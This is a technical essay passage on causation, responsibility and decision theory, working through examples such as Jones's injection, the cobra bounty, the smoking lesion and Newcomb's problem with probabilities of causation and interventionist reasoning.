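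The but-for test makes the arithmetic easiest, although Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, considers it badly inadequate as a general account of causation. If Jones injects, the injection leads to a death with probability 0.9. The death depends on his act only when the patient has the allergy and not the disease, so the injection is a but-for cause with probability 0.72. In the remaining 0.18, the patient would have died anyway. Beckers's 2019 definition counts the injection as a cause there too, so it gives 0.9.

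The two quantities differ more for the first sniper. If he thinks his colleague will fire with probability 0.9, not firing lowers the probability of the victim's death only from 1 to 0.9. But it lowers the probability that he causes the death from 1 to 0, if each bullet that hits counts as a cause.

The calculation should also set the act by intervention. In Halpern's forest-fire example, someone is unsure which of three contexts is the actual one and gives each a probability of 1/3. Lightning strikes in all of them. In the first, nobody drops a match and lightning is enough to start the fire. In the second, an arsonist drops a match and either source would be enough. In the third, the arsonist drops a match and the fire requires both. The forest burns in every context, so the probability of a fire is 1, but the probability that a dropped match caused it is 2/3, because nobody drops one in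 the first context. An arsonist deciding whether to drop the match needs the probability that dropping it would cause the fire. Setting the match variable to 1 makes the match a cause in all three contexts, by Halpern's definition, so this probability is 1.

### Beliefs about combinations

We needed only Jones's probabilities for the allergy and the disease to work out the probability of death. His belief that the two were independent didn't affect the 0.9 or the 0.2, but it did affect the 0.72, the probability of having one condition without the other.

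*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how far the two interventional probabilities constrain this third number, called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. It is the probability that the outcome would occur with the act and would not occur without it. It is at least the difference between the two interventional probabilities, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and at most the smaller of the probability of death with the injection (0.9) and the probability of survival without it (0.8). So it lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

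Both limits are possible. If Jones thinks that everyone with the disease also has the allergy, the patient has both with probability 0.2, which leaves 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the allergy alone. If he thinks the two overlap as little as possible, the patient has both with probability 0.1 (it can't be less, because 0.9 and 0.2 sum to 1.1), which leaves 0.8. Tian and Pearl prove that the lower limit is exact when the act can never prevent the outcome, which in this example means that the injection would save no patients.

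They also define a probability for use after the event. Suppose a coroner shares Jones's probabilities and learns only that Jones gave the injection and that the patient died. If Jones's decision is no evidence about the patient's health, the probability that the patient would have lived without the injection is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone legally responsible if their act more than doubled the risk. The injection multiplied the risk of death by 4.5. But if the coroner then finds that the patient had the disease, the probability that the patient would have lived without the injection falls from 0.8 to 0.

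### When the context leaves the outcome open

All these calculations assume that a context determines what would happen under every choice. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that this is unrealistic. His example is a patient who doesn't receive a treatment and doesn't recover. An ordinary causal model has to include a fact about whether the treatment would have worked on this patient. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom he quotes, object that such facts make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix the entire future. Beckers makes the more modest objection that even if the universe is deterministic, whatever determines the outcome may not divide neatly into variables connected by stable equations.

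His alternative allows an equation to have several possible results, each with its own probability. Jones's model could then leave out Allergy and Disease and specify that the patient dies with probability 0.9 after an injection and 0.2 without one. The interventional probabilities are the same as before, but the objective half of the setting changes. Given that Jones injected and the patient died, the model contains no fact about whether this patient would otherwise have lived, only a 0.2 probability that the patient would have died without the injection. So the real difference is no longer restricted to 1, 0 or −1.

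The probability that death would occur with the injection and not without it is again 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Jones no longer has any beliefs about how the allergy and the disease go together, and the multiplication instead follows from Beckers's rule that, given what actually happened, the results of different interventions are independent. Beckers acknowledges that this use of the rule requires a very strong assumption, that the model already includes every relevant variable. The assumption would fail, for instance, if some unmodelled weakness made patients more likely to die both with the injection and without it. No experiment could test the 0.72 directly, because nobody can both give and withhold the same injection. A definition of responsibility may need the assumption if it compares probabilities of causing death, but not if it compares probabilities of death.

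## What can the agent be unsure or mistaken about?

Jones knew how the medicine worked and was unsure only about the patient's health, but people can be ignorant in other ways. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a drug. She may not know whether the patient has high blood pressure, which is ignorance of the context. She may not know whether the drug harms people with high blood pressure, which is ignorance of the equations. If the patient takes a herbal remedy that reacts with the drug and the doctor has never heard of such remedies, her model lacks a variable.

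### A probability over causal settings

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern use a similar example of a doctor to distinguish uncertainty about the true situation from uncertainty about how the world works. They represent both with an epistemic state, a pair (K, Pr). K is the set of causal settings that the agent considers possible before acting, and Pr gives each a probability. Settings in K can differ in their equations, their contexts or both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adopted this representation, as did Beckers in 2023.

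Suppose the doctor assigns probability 0.3 to the patient having high blood pressure and probability 0.2 to the drug being dangerous for such people, and treats the two as independent. In the harmful model, Death = Drug ∧ Pressure, while in the harmless model, Death = 0 whatever she does.

| Model | Pressure | Probability | Death if she prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
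| Harmless | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

The interventional probability of an outcome is now the total probability of the settings (M, u) in K where [D←d] O=o holds. Death has probability 0.06 if she prescribes the drug and 0 if she doesn't.

Beckers's 2019 version gives the agent a single model, M_A, which can't represent this doctor. With one equation for Death in terms of Drug and Pressure, the probability of death after prescribing can be 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, but it can't be 0.06 unless we misreport what she thinks about the patient's blood pressure. So a single model can represent someone who is wrong about the equations, as Jones was in Beckers's original story, but not someone who is unsure about them. A single model may still be closer to how people think. Halpern and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people keep one causal hypothesis at a time and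 revise it in small steps.

An agent who doesn't know the context also needs different information from one who doesn't know the equations. If the doctor measures the patient's blood pressure, the probability of death after prescribing becomes 0.2 or 0, depending on the reading. If she looks up the research on the drug, that probability becomes 0.3 or 0, depending on what she finds. She can use the research for every patient she treats, but the blood pressure reading applies only to this one.

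### Folding several models into one

A modeller can still give the doctor a single model by adding a variable, as we did with Allergy and Disease in Jones's case. Let Danger be an exogenous variable that is 1 if the drug harms people with high blood pressure. The equation becomes Death = Drug ∧ Pressure ∧ Danger, and the probability of death if she prescribes is again 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Halpern's forest-fire example works the same way.

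The method works for any finite list of models M1, …, Mk with the same signature. We add an exogenous variable W, whose value is the index of the true model, and give each endogenous variable X the equation "if W = i, use the equation for X in Mi". A context of the combined model is a pair (u, i). When W = i, the combined model has the equations of Mi, so every endogenous variable has the value it has in (Mi, u).

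This remains true after an intervention, because setting X to x replaces the same equation in the combined model as in Mi. The intervention can't change W, which is exogenous. Halpern and Piermont (2024) explain in *Subjective Causality* that a model takes the values of its exogenous variables as given. If agents could intervene on W, the doctor could make the drug safe by deciding that it was. So if each context (u, i) has the same probability that (Mi, u) had in the epistemic state, every interventional probability stays the same.

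Folding has a drawback when the models disagree about the direction of causation, because the diagram of the combined model then contains a loop. People with MBAs earn more than people without them, and someone may be unsure whether the degree raises pay or whether people who will earn well tend to take it. Let T be an exogenous variable for talent. In the first model, Degree = T and Pay = Degree. In the second, Pay = T and Degree = Pay. In the combined model, Pay depends on Degree when W = 1, and Degree depends on Pay when W = 2. The diagram therefore has arrows in both directions between Degree and Pay, even though there is no loop in any single context.

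The calculations still work, because we can solve the equations in order once we know W. Chockler and Halpern say this is enough for their purposes. But Halpern's 2014 definition requires one ordering of the variables that works in every context, and Beckers excludes any model in which a variable is its own ancestor. Someone who wants to combine models with opposite arrows into one has to relax these definitions or keep the models separate.

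Folding also hides a difference that matters over time. Danger stays the same from one patient to the next, while Pressure may change, but the model doesn't show this once both are part of the context.

### When the agent lacks a variable

Folding requires the models to share a signature. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that all the models in K do, as does Beckers. They present this as a simplification, but it is a substantial one. Halpern and Piermont point out that interest rates are endogenous for the Federal Reserve, which decides whether to change them, and probably exogenous for a company that must borrow at the current rate. If the true model includes the Federal Reserve's decision, its signature differs from that of the company's model.

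An agent whose model lacks a variable may also lack some of the probabilities that a definition of responsibility compares. If the hotel guest whose light switch causes a short circuit has no variable for short circuits in her model of the room, the probability of one given that she turns on the light is undefined, so it can't be compared with the probability given that she leaves the switch alone. The same problem arises if her model lacks one of her own agent variables. If she doesn't know about the second, safe switch behind the curtain, she has no probabilities for what would happen if she used it.

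The easy repair is to treat a missing probability as 0. Chockler and Halpern in effect do this when they describe a doctor who is not aware of a drug's side effects. They leave every setting in which the drug kills out of K. But a doctor who had studied the drug carefully and was certain that it was safe would have the same K. The two doctors differ in a way that *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) makes precise with the principle that anyone who is aware of an event is also aware of its opposite. The doctor who is certain gives "the drug is dangerous" probability 0 and "the drug is safe" probability 1. The doctor who has never considered the question gives neither of them a probability. (Whether either doctor has an excuse is a separate question.)

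Economists have found it hard to represent unawareness. Their standard framework begins with a set of possible states and specifies which ones the agent can't tell apart. Rathke's *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) describes a classic result that, given some widely accepted properties of knowledge, an agent in this framework who is unaware of something must be aware of everything. Rathke proposes a different definition of knowledge to avoid the contradiction. An epistemic state has much the same form, with causal settings as its states, so removing some settings from K is probably not enough to represent unawareness.

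A missing variable can also distort the probabilities that the agent does have. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) suppose that an MBA has no effect on pay. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to take the degree and to earn well. Experience also raises pay but is unrelated to the degree. A business school runs an advertising campaign that draws an employee's attention to experience, but not to ability or social skills.

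The employee knows the true statistics for every variable he is aware of. He sees that experience and degrees are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with the same pay. Only one causal diagram of the three variables fits this pattern, with arrows from both the degree and experience to pay. From these true statistics, he wrongly concludes that the degree raises pay.

His employer can't easily talk him out of the false arrow between degrees and pay. If the employer tells him about ability, he finds that degrees and pay are still correlated among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both. The employer has to tell him about every common cause to remove the arrow. Burkovskaya and Starkov also show that a model that omits variables is refutable only if the omission led the agent to reverse an arrow or add one that doesn't exist.

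Suppose that ability is the only common cause of taking the degree and earning well. Half of all employees are able, and all of them earn well, while none of the others do. Of the able employees, 80 per cent take the degree, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Then 80 per cent of people with the degree earn well, but only 20 per cent of people without it do. An employee who is unaware of ability and takes these figures as the effect of the degree believes that it would raise his chance of good pay by 0.6. In fact, the interventional probability of good pay for someone picked at random is 0.5 with or without the degree. If the employee turns down the degree and his pay stays low, he meets the epistemic condition for being responsible for his low pay, because he believes he could have made it less likely. He doesn't meet the causal condition, because the degree has no effect on pay in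 the true model.

D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, drop the shared signature. They treat every causal model as someone's imperfect representation, and they connect different people's models through causal abstractions, which translate a detailed model into a coarser one while preserving the results of interventions. This would suit an agent who thinks about "the weather" where the modeller has separate variables for wind and rain. It would not help with the employee, because he is mistaken about what the degree does. D'Acunto and Battiloro also think it is a mistake to ask for the unique true causal description of a system. A theory of responsibility can't easily accept this, because without an objective model there would be no fact about whether the choice caused the outcome.

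### Learning from results

People can correct some of these errors by acting and seeing what happens. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), Halpern and colleagues model an agent who does this over many periods.

1. She starts with a probability for each causal model. One model is true and stays true, while the context varies at random from one period to the next. She knows how likely each context is, so her lasting uncertainty is about the equations.
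2. She chooses an action, taking into account both the utility she expects now and the value of what she might learn for later periods, which she discounts by a factor δ between 0 and 1.
3. She observes the result, o, and updates by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a model M is Pr(M) × π(M, o), divided by the sum of the same product over all models. Here π(M, o) is the total probability of the contexts in which M would produce that result.
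4. If every model she believed in gave the result probability 0, this rule would have her divide 0 by 0. She then switches to a different set of beliefs about the models that can explain what she saw.

To allow for the last step, Halpern and colleagues give her a conditional probability system, which contains a separate probability distribution for each set of models that could remain after she sees the evidence. These distributions must agree with the ordinary rule for conditional probability wherever it applies. The fallback beliefs are the modeller's description of what she would come to think if something happened that she had considered impossible, so she doesn't need to have them in mind beforehand.

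A steady state is a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is best according to the beliefs and its results never change them, so the agent repeats the action forever. Halpern and colleagues prove that she always reaches a steady state if there is only one possible context and the true model is among those she could come to believe. Without randomness, she changes her beliefs only when she rules out a model, and the number of models is finite, so the changes must eventually stop, though possibly before she has found the true model.

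### The cobra bounty

The colonial governor who paid for dead cobras had the wrong equations. Let B be 1 if there is a bounty, H be 1 if people hunt snakes, R be 1 if they breed them, and S be the number of snakes on a scale from 0 to 2. In both the true model and the governor's, people hunt if and only if there is a bounty, so H = B. The models differ over the snakes:

- In the governor's model, S = 1 − H.
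- In the true model, S = 1 − H + 2R, and people breed snakes if and only if there is a bounty.

The governor's utility is −2S − (B × H), so each unit of snakes lowers it by 2 and paying hunters lowers it by 1.

| Choice | Snakes he expects | Utility he expects | Actual snakes | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

He expects −1 if he offers the bounty and −2 if he doesn't, so he offers it, but he gets −5. His model gave this result probability 0, so he falls back on the true model and withdraws the bounty, which puts him in a steady state.

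He discovers the truth only because Halpern and colleagues chose his fallback beliefs that way. He observes the snakes and the hunting but not the breeding, so he could just as well have concluded that bounties somehow attract snakes, with the equation S = 1 + B, which also predicts 2 with a bounty and 1 without. With this false model, he would still do the right thing and withdraw the bounty, but he would see exactly what he expected and never find out about the breeders.

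When he first offered the bounty, he thought the number of snakes could not increase, whatever he did. By his own probabilities, no other choice would have made an increase less likely, so he didn't meet the epistemic condition. He would have met it if he had kept the bounty after learning that it increased the number of snakes.

Halpern and colleagues say that the governor may be unaware of breeding or may just not be paying attention to it. In both cases, they keep R in the signature and give him a model in which R affects nothing, which turns a missing variable into a mistake about the equations. This is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish a governor who has dismissed the possibility of breeding from one who has never thought of it.

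### The sunrise ritual

The governor was lucky that his mistake led him to do something that exposed it. In another of the paper's examples, an imaginary tribe called the Aitions get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual, because they believe that their god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. Their model says that the sun rises if and only if they perform the ritual, when in the true model it always rises.

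They expect a utility of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they don't, so they perform it. The sun rises, as both models predict, and their beliefs don't change. Skipping the ritual once would refute their model, but they believe that would be a disastrous mistake. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give the more familiar example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway.

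The Aitions are certain of their model, but they could get stuck performing the ritual even if they had serious doubts. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 and performing the ritual is worth −1, which fits the figures of 9 and 0, and δ is 0.9. Performing the ritual every day is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If they skip it once and their religion is true, they get 0 that day and then go back to the ritual, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 in total. If their religion is false, they never need to perform the ritual again, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

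Let p be the tribe's probability that its religion is false. Skipping the ritual is then worth 100p + 81(1 − p), which is more than 90 only if p is greater than 9/19, or about 0.47. So a tribe that was only 60 per cent sure of its religion would still perform the ritual every day. The sunrise would never be evidence for or against the religion, so the tribe would remain 60 per cent sure for ever. A more patient tribe, with a δ of 0.99, would try a day without the ritual if p was above about 0.08.

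Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent who suspects that the truth is something she hasn't thought of. She can't assign a probability to a model she has never imagined, so she gives each action a probability ξ of leading to a surprise and puts a value v\* on being surprised. The action is then worth ξ × v\* plus (1 − ξ) times what it would be worth without a surprise. If the Aitions think that only skipping the ritual could surprise them, and that they would go back to it if nothing surprising happened, the calculation is the same as before with ξ in place of p and v\* in place of 100. A vague feeling that they might be missing something would not be enough to make them skip the ritual.

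The example also shows that people can have the beliefs that responsibility requires without being responsible. The Aitions believe that the sun would not have risen if they had slept in, but they aren't responsible for the sunrise because their ritual doesn't cause it.

### Switching for ever

When outcomes are random, the agent may not even settle on one choice. In the paper's third example, she chooses right or left in each round and either wins or loses. She thinks one of two models is true. In model R, right wins with probability 0.75 and left with probability 0.5. In model L, these probabilities are swapped. In fact, both choices win with probability 0.5.

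Suppose she starts with probability 0.5 for each model, tries right first, and then always picks the side more likely to win. Her first few rounds might go like this:

| Round | Choice | Result | Probability of model R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Loses | 0.33 |
| 2 | Left | Wins | 0.25 |
| 3 | Left | Loses | 0.40 |
| 4 | Left | Loses | 0.57 |

After the fourth round, she goes back to right. She can never settle on one side. If she kept choosing right, she would win about half the time, as model L predicts. She would become more and more confident in model L, and according to model L she should choose left. The same argument applies to left.

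Both of her models allow for wins and losses on either side, so she never sees anything she considered impossible and never uses her fallback beliefs. She started the true model at probability 0, and Bayes' rule can't raise that. The governor abandoned his false model because its predictions were definite enough for what he observed to contradict them.

The Aitions' false model works well for them because they make every morning the same as the one before, so they don't have to generalise. Their success therefore doesn't contradict a proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, cited by Ambuehl and colleagues, that any agent who can generalise well across different circumstances must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly.

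Errors of this kind may do the agent little harm. Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, studies people who learn the effects of their actions from statistics that their own choices help to produce, and who control for the wrong variables when they interpret them. He calculates the most they can lose in a steady state, and finds that the loss is much smaller when the variables some people control for include all those that others do. But a mistake can matter for judgements of responsibility even if the agent loses nothing by it. The agent who keeps switching wins as often as anyone could, but whenever she favours one of her models, she is wrong to think that the other choice would have changed her chances.

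## Is a choice still an intervention if it has causes of its own?

The calculations so far have set the agent's act by intervention, which disconnects the act from its usual causes. But real choices have causes, and sometimes one of those causes also affects the outcome, as ability affected both degrees and pay in the MBA example. The act is then evidence about the outcome even if it doesn't affect the outcome.

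The usual example is the smoking lesion, which goes back to a hypothesis of the statistician R. A. Fisher. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Half the population has the lesion. Of the people who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 50 per cent get cancer. Of the people who don't, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same goes for people without it. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows:

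| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| No lesion | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 210 | 500 | 90 |

To condition on smoking, we look only at the 500 smokers. Of these, 210 get cancer, so the probability of cancer given smoking is 210/500 = 0.42. Of the 500 non-smokers, 90 get cancer, so the probability given not smoking is 90/500 = 0.18. To intervene, we imagine making all 1,000 people smoke. This doesn't change who has the lesion, so 500 people still have it and 250 of them get cancer, along with 50 of the other 500. The interventional probability of cancer is therefore 300/1,000 = 0.30, and it is also 0.30 if we stop everyone from smoking.

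Conditioning on an act discards every context in which the agent does something else and scales up the weights of the rest, while intervening keeps every context at its original weight. The two methods agree for Jones's injection if his decision had nothing to do with the patient's health, but they differ for the smokers because of the lesion.

### What should the smoker do?

Suppose a woman doesn't know whether she has the lesion. She enjoys smoking, which adds 10 to her utility, while cancer would subtract 100. Evidential decision theorists think she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on her choosing it. That is 10 − 0.42 × 100 = −32 for smoking and −0.18 × 100 = −18 for abstaining, so they think she should abstain. Causal decision theorists use interventional probabilities, which give 10 − 0.30 × 100 = −20 for smoking and −0.30 × 100 = −30 for abstaining,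 so they think she should smoke.

The causal answer seems right, because abstaining would be good news about her genes but wouldn't change them. Some philosophers reply that evidential decision theorists can reach the same answer. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice the craving before she decides, and her decision then gives her no more information about the lesion. If everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does, her probability of cancer after noticing it is 0.5 whether or not she smokes. But as Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*, this reply doesn't cover every case, because an act can carry information that the inclination doesn't.

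### The case for treating choices as interventions

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, suggested that the two camps don't need different rules. Both can maximise expected utility conditional on what the agent does, but they disagree about what that is. One side conditions on the event that she smokes, the other on an action that brings this event about. (Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, similarly argues that the probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities of a certain kind.)

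Suppose we add a variable I for the woman's decision, with an arrow from I to smoking and no arrows into I. People who use causal diagrams usually assume the causal Markov condition, which implies that two variables are statistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have conditioned on something that both of them affect. None of these holds for I and the lesion, so deciding to smoke is no evidence that she has it. Her probability of cancer conditional on I is 0.30 whatever she decides, so the evidential rule gives the same answer as the causal rule.

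Glymour and Meek left open whether agents should see themselves as intervening. Pearl thinks they should, and in his book *Causality* he distinguishes acts from actions. An act is what an observer sees. It results from the agent's beliefs, character and surroundings, so the observer can predict it and use it as evidence. An action is an option the agent is still considering, and from her point of view it is neither predictable nor evidence of anything. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock also understands causal decision theory in terms of interventions.

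### What if nothing else could have moved the act?

In this proposal, an intervention is an event that causes the act and is independent of the act's other causes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no such event. An agent's dispositions may fully determine what she does, as a program determines what a robot does, and she still has to decide. Even where an independent cause exists, it may not be her doing. If random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her reach for a cigarette, they count as interventions in the technical sense, but nobody would assess her options by asking what would happen if a fluctuation moved her arm.

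Both objections seem right, but neither counts against interventional probabilities as defined earlier. We can replace an equation in a model without supposing that anything in the world could have changed the act. For example, even if the first sniper's orders and character made it certain that he would shoot, we can work out what would have happened if he had held his fire. Whether he had enough control to be responsible is a separate question.

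Schwarz also discusses a problem, raised by Stern, about agents who are unsure of the chances. Suppose the woman thinks two causal models are equally likely. In the first, the chance that she decides to smoke is 0.9 and so is the chance of cancer. In the second, both chances are 0.1. The decision and the cancer are independent in each model. But deciding to smoke is evidence for the first model, and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Her probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she decides not to smoke, it is 0.18. So conditioning on an intervention produces a correlation that she knows is not causal.

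Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this by calculating the value of each act within each model and averaging the results, weighted by the probabilities the agent gave the models beforehand. The probability of cancer is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts. The doctor's interventional probabilities were calculated the same way when she was unsure whether the drug was dangerous.

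Schwarz concluded that, with this averaging, decision theorists could do without interventions, but he writes in *IDT again* that Stern convinced him it is not so easy.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern explores another way to save Glymour and Meek's idea, which is to require that every option have the same chance just before a genuine choice. Both of the woman's models would then give her decision to smoke a chance of 0.5, so the decision would not be evidence for either. Stern doesn't commit to this view, and it would create a problem for a theory of responsibility. If 80 per cent of people with the lesion smoke because that is their chance of deciding to, none of them makes a genuine choice. People whose firm habits or strong character make one option more likely wouldn't make genuine choices either.

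Knowing the future creates a different problem. In another of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a dangerous genetic disorder. Suppose that one baby in ten has the disorder and that a baby is underweight if and only if it has the disorder or its mother smokes. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the disorder is 0.1 if she smokes and 1 if she doesn't. Smoking would therefore be strong evidence against the disorder, but it would be absurd to start for that reason, since smoking can't remove the disorder. The causal Markov condition allows the correlation because she has conditioned on the baby's weight, which smoking and the disorder both affect. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* proposes a special way of updating on such evidence.

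In this example, the oracle tells the agent what her act will lead to before she acts. Her epistemic state can therefore include this news, even under the rule that it should contain only what she believed before acting.

### Can people assign probabilities to their own choices?

Ordinary conditioning on an act means dividing by its probability, so the agent seems to need a probability for her own choice. Calculating the interventional figure of 0.30 required only the probability of the lesion. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would count this as an advantage, because they think an agent's probabilities for her own choices have no useful role during deliberation.

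Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose a diner who prefers red wine to white hasn't ordered yet, and someone offers him a ticket that pays £10 if he orders red. He can buy the ticket and then order red, so he loses nothing at any price up to £10. If the price he would pay measures his probability of ordering red, he must be certain that he will order it. But Levi also thinks that someone who is still choosing must regard every option as a serious possibility. If the diner is certain that he will order red, he has only one option, and there is nothing for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi's point is that the diner couldn't use a probability for red to calculate expected values, not that having one would be contradictory.

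Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, rejects the argument because the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and order red doesn't show what he would pay for the ticket by itself. Levi replies that to consider the ticket by itself, the diner would have to treat his order as outside his control, and then he would no longer be deliberating about it.

On the other side, Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that deliberating agents can have probabilities for their options and that these probabilities have many possible uses. Liu and Price discuss several of his examples in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). In one, someone works out how likely an unidentified person is to choose each option, then discovers that he is that person. It would be odd if his probabilities had to disappear at that moment. In another, a man is deciding between a holiday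 in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he has none for her worrying either.

Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. If a detective was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence, it would be misleading to report that she is still 75 per cent sure. They add that much of the dispute is about what to call a degree of belief.

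For judging responsibility, the dispute usually doesn't matter. The man choosing a holiday may have no overall probability that his wife will worry, but he knows that the probability is 1 if he goes to Iraq and 0 if he goes to Italy, and those are the two numbers we would compare. The pregnant woman's case is an exception. If she had thought herself equally likely to smoke or not, the oracle's news would raise her probability for the genetic condition from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. If she had been certain that she wouldn't smoke, the news would raise it to 1.

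Even people who agree with Levi can let an agent predict what she will do at other times. Someone deciding whether to keep cigarettes in the house can ask how likely she would be to smoke them.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of a predicted choice. You see two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that you would take only that box.

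Conditional on taking one box, your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, they are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. A causal decision theorist notes that the money is already in place. If q is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

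The causal structure of Newcomb's problem resembles that of the smoking lesion problem. Your disposition affects both your choice and the prediction, just as the lesion affects both smoking and cancer. Yet many people who would smoke in the lesion problem would also take one box in Newcomb's, perhaps because people who take one box nearly always get a million dollars.

The predictor's record also gives you a reason to doubt that you are intervening, since nobody could predict an act that was independent of everything before it. If he could not be wrong, nothing but your disposition could affect your choice. *Decision and Intervention* (Stern 2019) argues that agents can reasonably be unsure whether they are intervening and that a decision theory should take this uncertainty into account. Someone who instead treats the intervention as a change to an equation doesn't need to settle whether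 intervening is possible, but does need to choose which equation to change.

### Changing the policy instead of the act

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this choice explicit by adding a node for the agent's policy, of the same kind that Kenton and colleagues used to identify decisions. The policy determines how the agent acts, and the predictor bases his prediction on it. There are now three ways to evaluate taking one box:

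- Condition on the act. It is evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction, which favours one box.
- Intervene on the act. This cuts the arrow from the policy to the act, so the prediction stays as it was, which favours two boxes.
- Intervene on the policy. This changes both the act and the prediction, which favours one box.

Conditioning on the act and intervening on the policy can give different answers if the agent learns the prediction before acting. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if and only if he predicts that you will take it alone when you see it full. Once you have seen the million, your act is no evidence about whether it is there, so both evidential and causal decision theorists take the extra $1,000. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so they average only $11,000. Someone with a policy of taking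 only the second box when it is full averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed.

When two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Defecting is best if an intervention on one copy's policy doesn't affect the other copy, while cooperating is best if the intervention changes what the shared program does everywhere. Functional decision theorists use this broader kind of intervention.

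| Method | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (evidential) | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Intervene on the act (causal) | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Intervene on one's own policy (updateless causal) | one box | one box | defect |
| Intervene on the shared program (functional) | one box | one box | cooperate |

An experimenter could estimate the effects of acts by assigning them at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and the effects of policies by assigning policies at random. But as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to discover the effects of interventions on a shared program by experiment, even in principle.

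Intervening on the policy makes sense if you are deciding what kind of person to become before you meet the predictor. It is less convincing as a description of what you control once you are in front of the boxes, because the predictor has already used your policy to make its prediction.

### The decision theory as a variable

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents more of the agent in the causal model. The variable T is the decision theory the agent follows, and M_A is the agent's subjective model (Sjölander calls them D and M). M_A may depend on T, since a causal decision theorist may think harder about causes. Each person in the population is one context, so averaging over contexts means averaging over people.

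With these variables added, the smoking lesion story needs an explanation of how the lesion causes smoking. If someone follows either theory, T and M_A together determine whether she smokes, so the lesion can influence her choice only by affecting her theory or beliefs. It could also cause smoking among people who follow neither theory.

Sjölander defines expected utility in causal and evidential decision theory as an average over the whole population. He also introduces personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises what she expects her own utility to be. To compare the theories, he asks what a policy-maker would achieve by giving everyone the same theory, for example through education. His results depend on two assumptions:

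1. Everyone has correct beliefs about the quantities that her theory requires.
2. The theory affects people's utility only through what they do.

He proves from the first assumption that people who follow the same theory, whether evidential or causal decision theory, all act alike. Under both assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike. In the lesion example, a population that follows evidential decision theory and believes the existing statistics gives up smoking and averages −30, while one that follows causal decision theory smokes and averages −20.

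His last theorem is that, under the same assumptions, personal decision theory does at least as well as any other. Suppose smoking is better for 70 per cent of people and worse for the rest, and everyone's utility is 1 if they do what is better for them and 0 otherwise. Causal decision theorists all smoke and average 0.7, while personal decision theorists average 1.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because much of the advantage comes from better information. Under personal decision theory, a person with correct beliefs knows exactly what would happen to her under each act, while under the other theories she knows only averages. Many causal decision theorists also already have the agent use whatever she knows about her own case, and Sjölander himself suspects that some of them already meant something like his personal theory.

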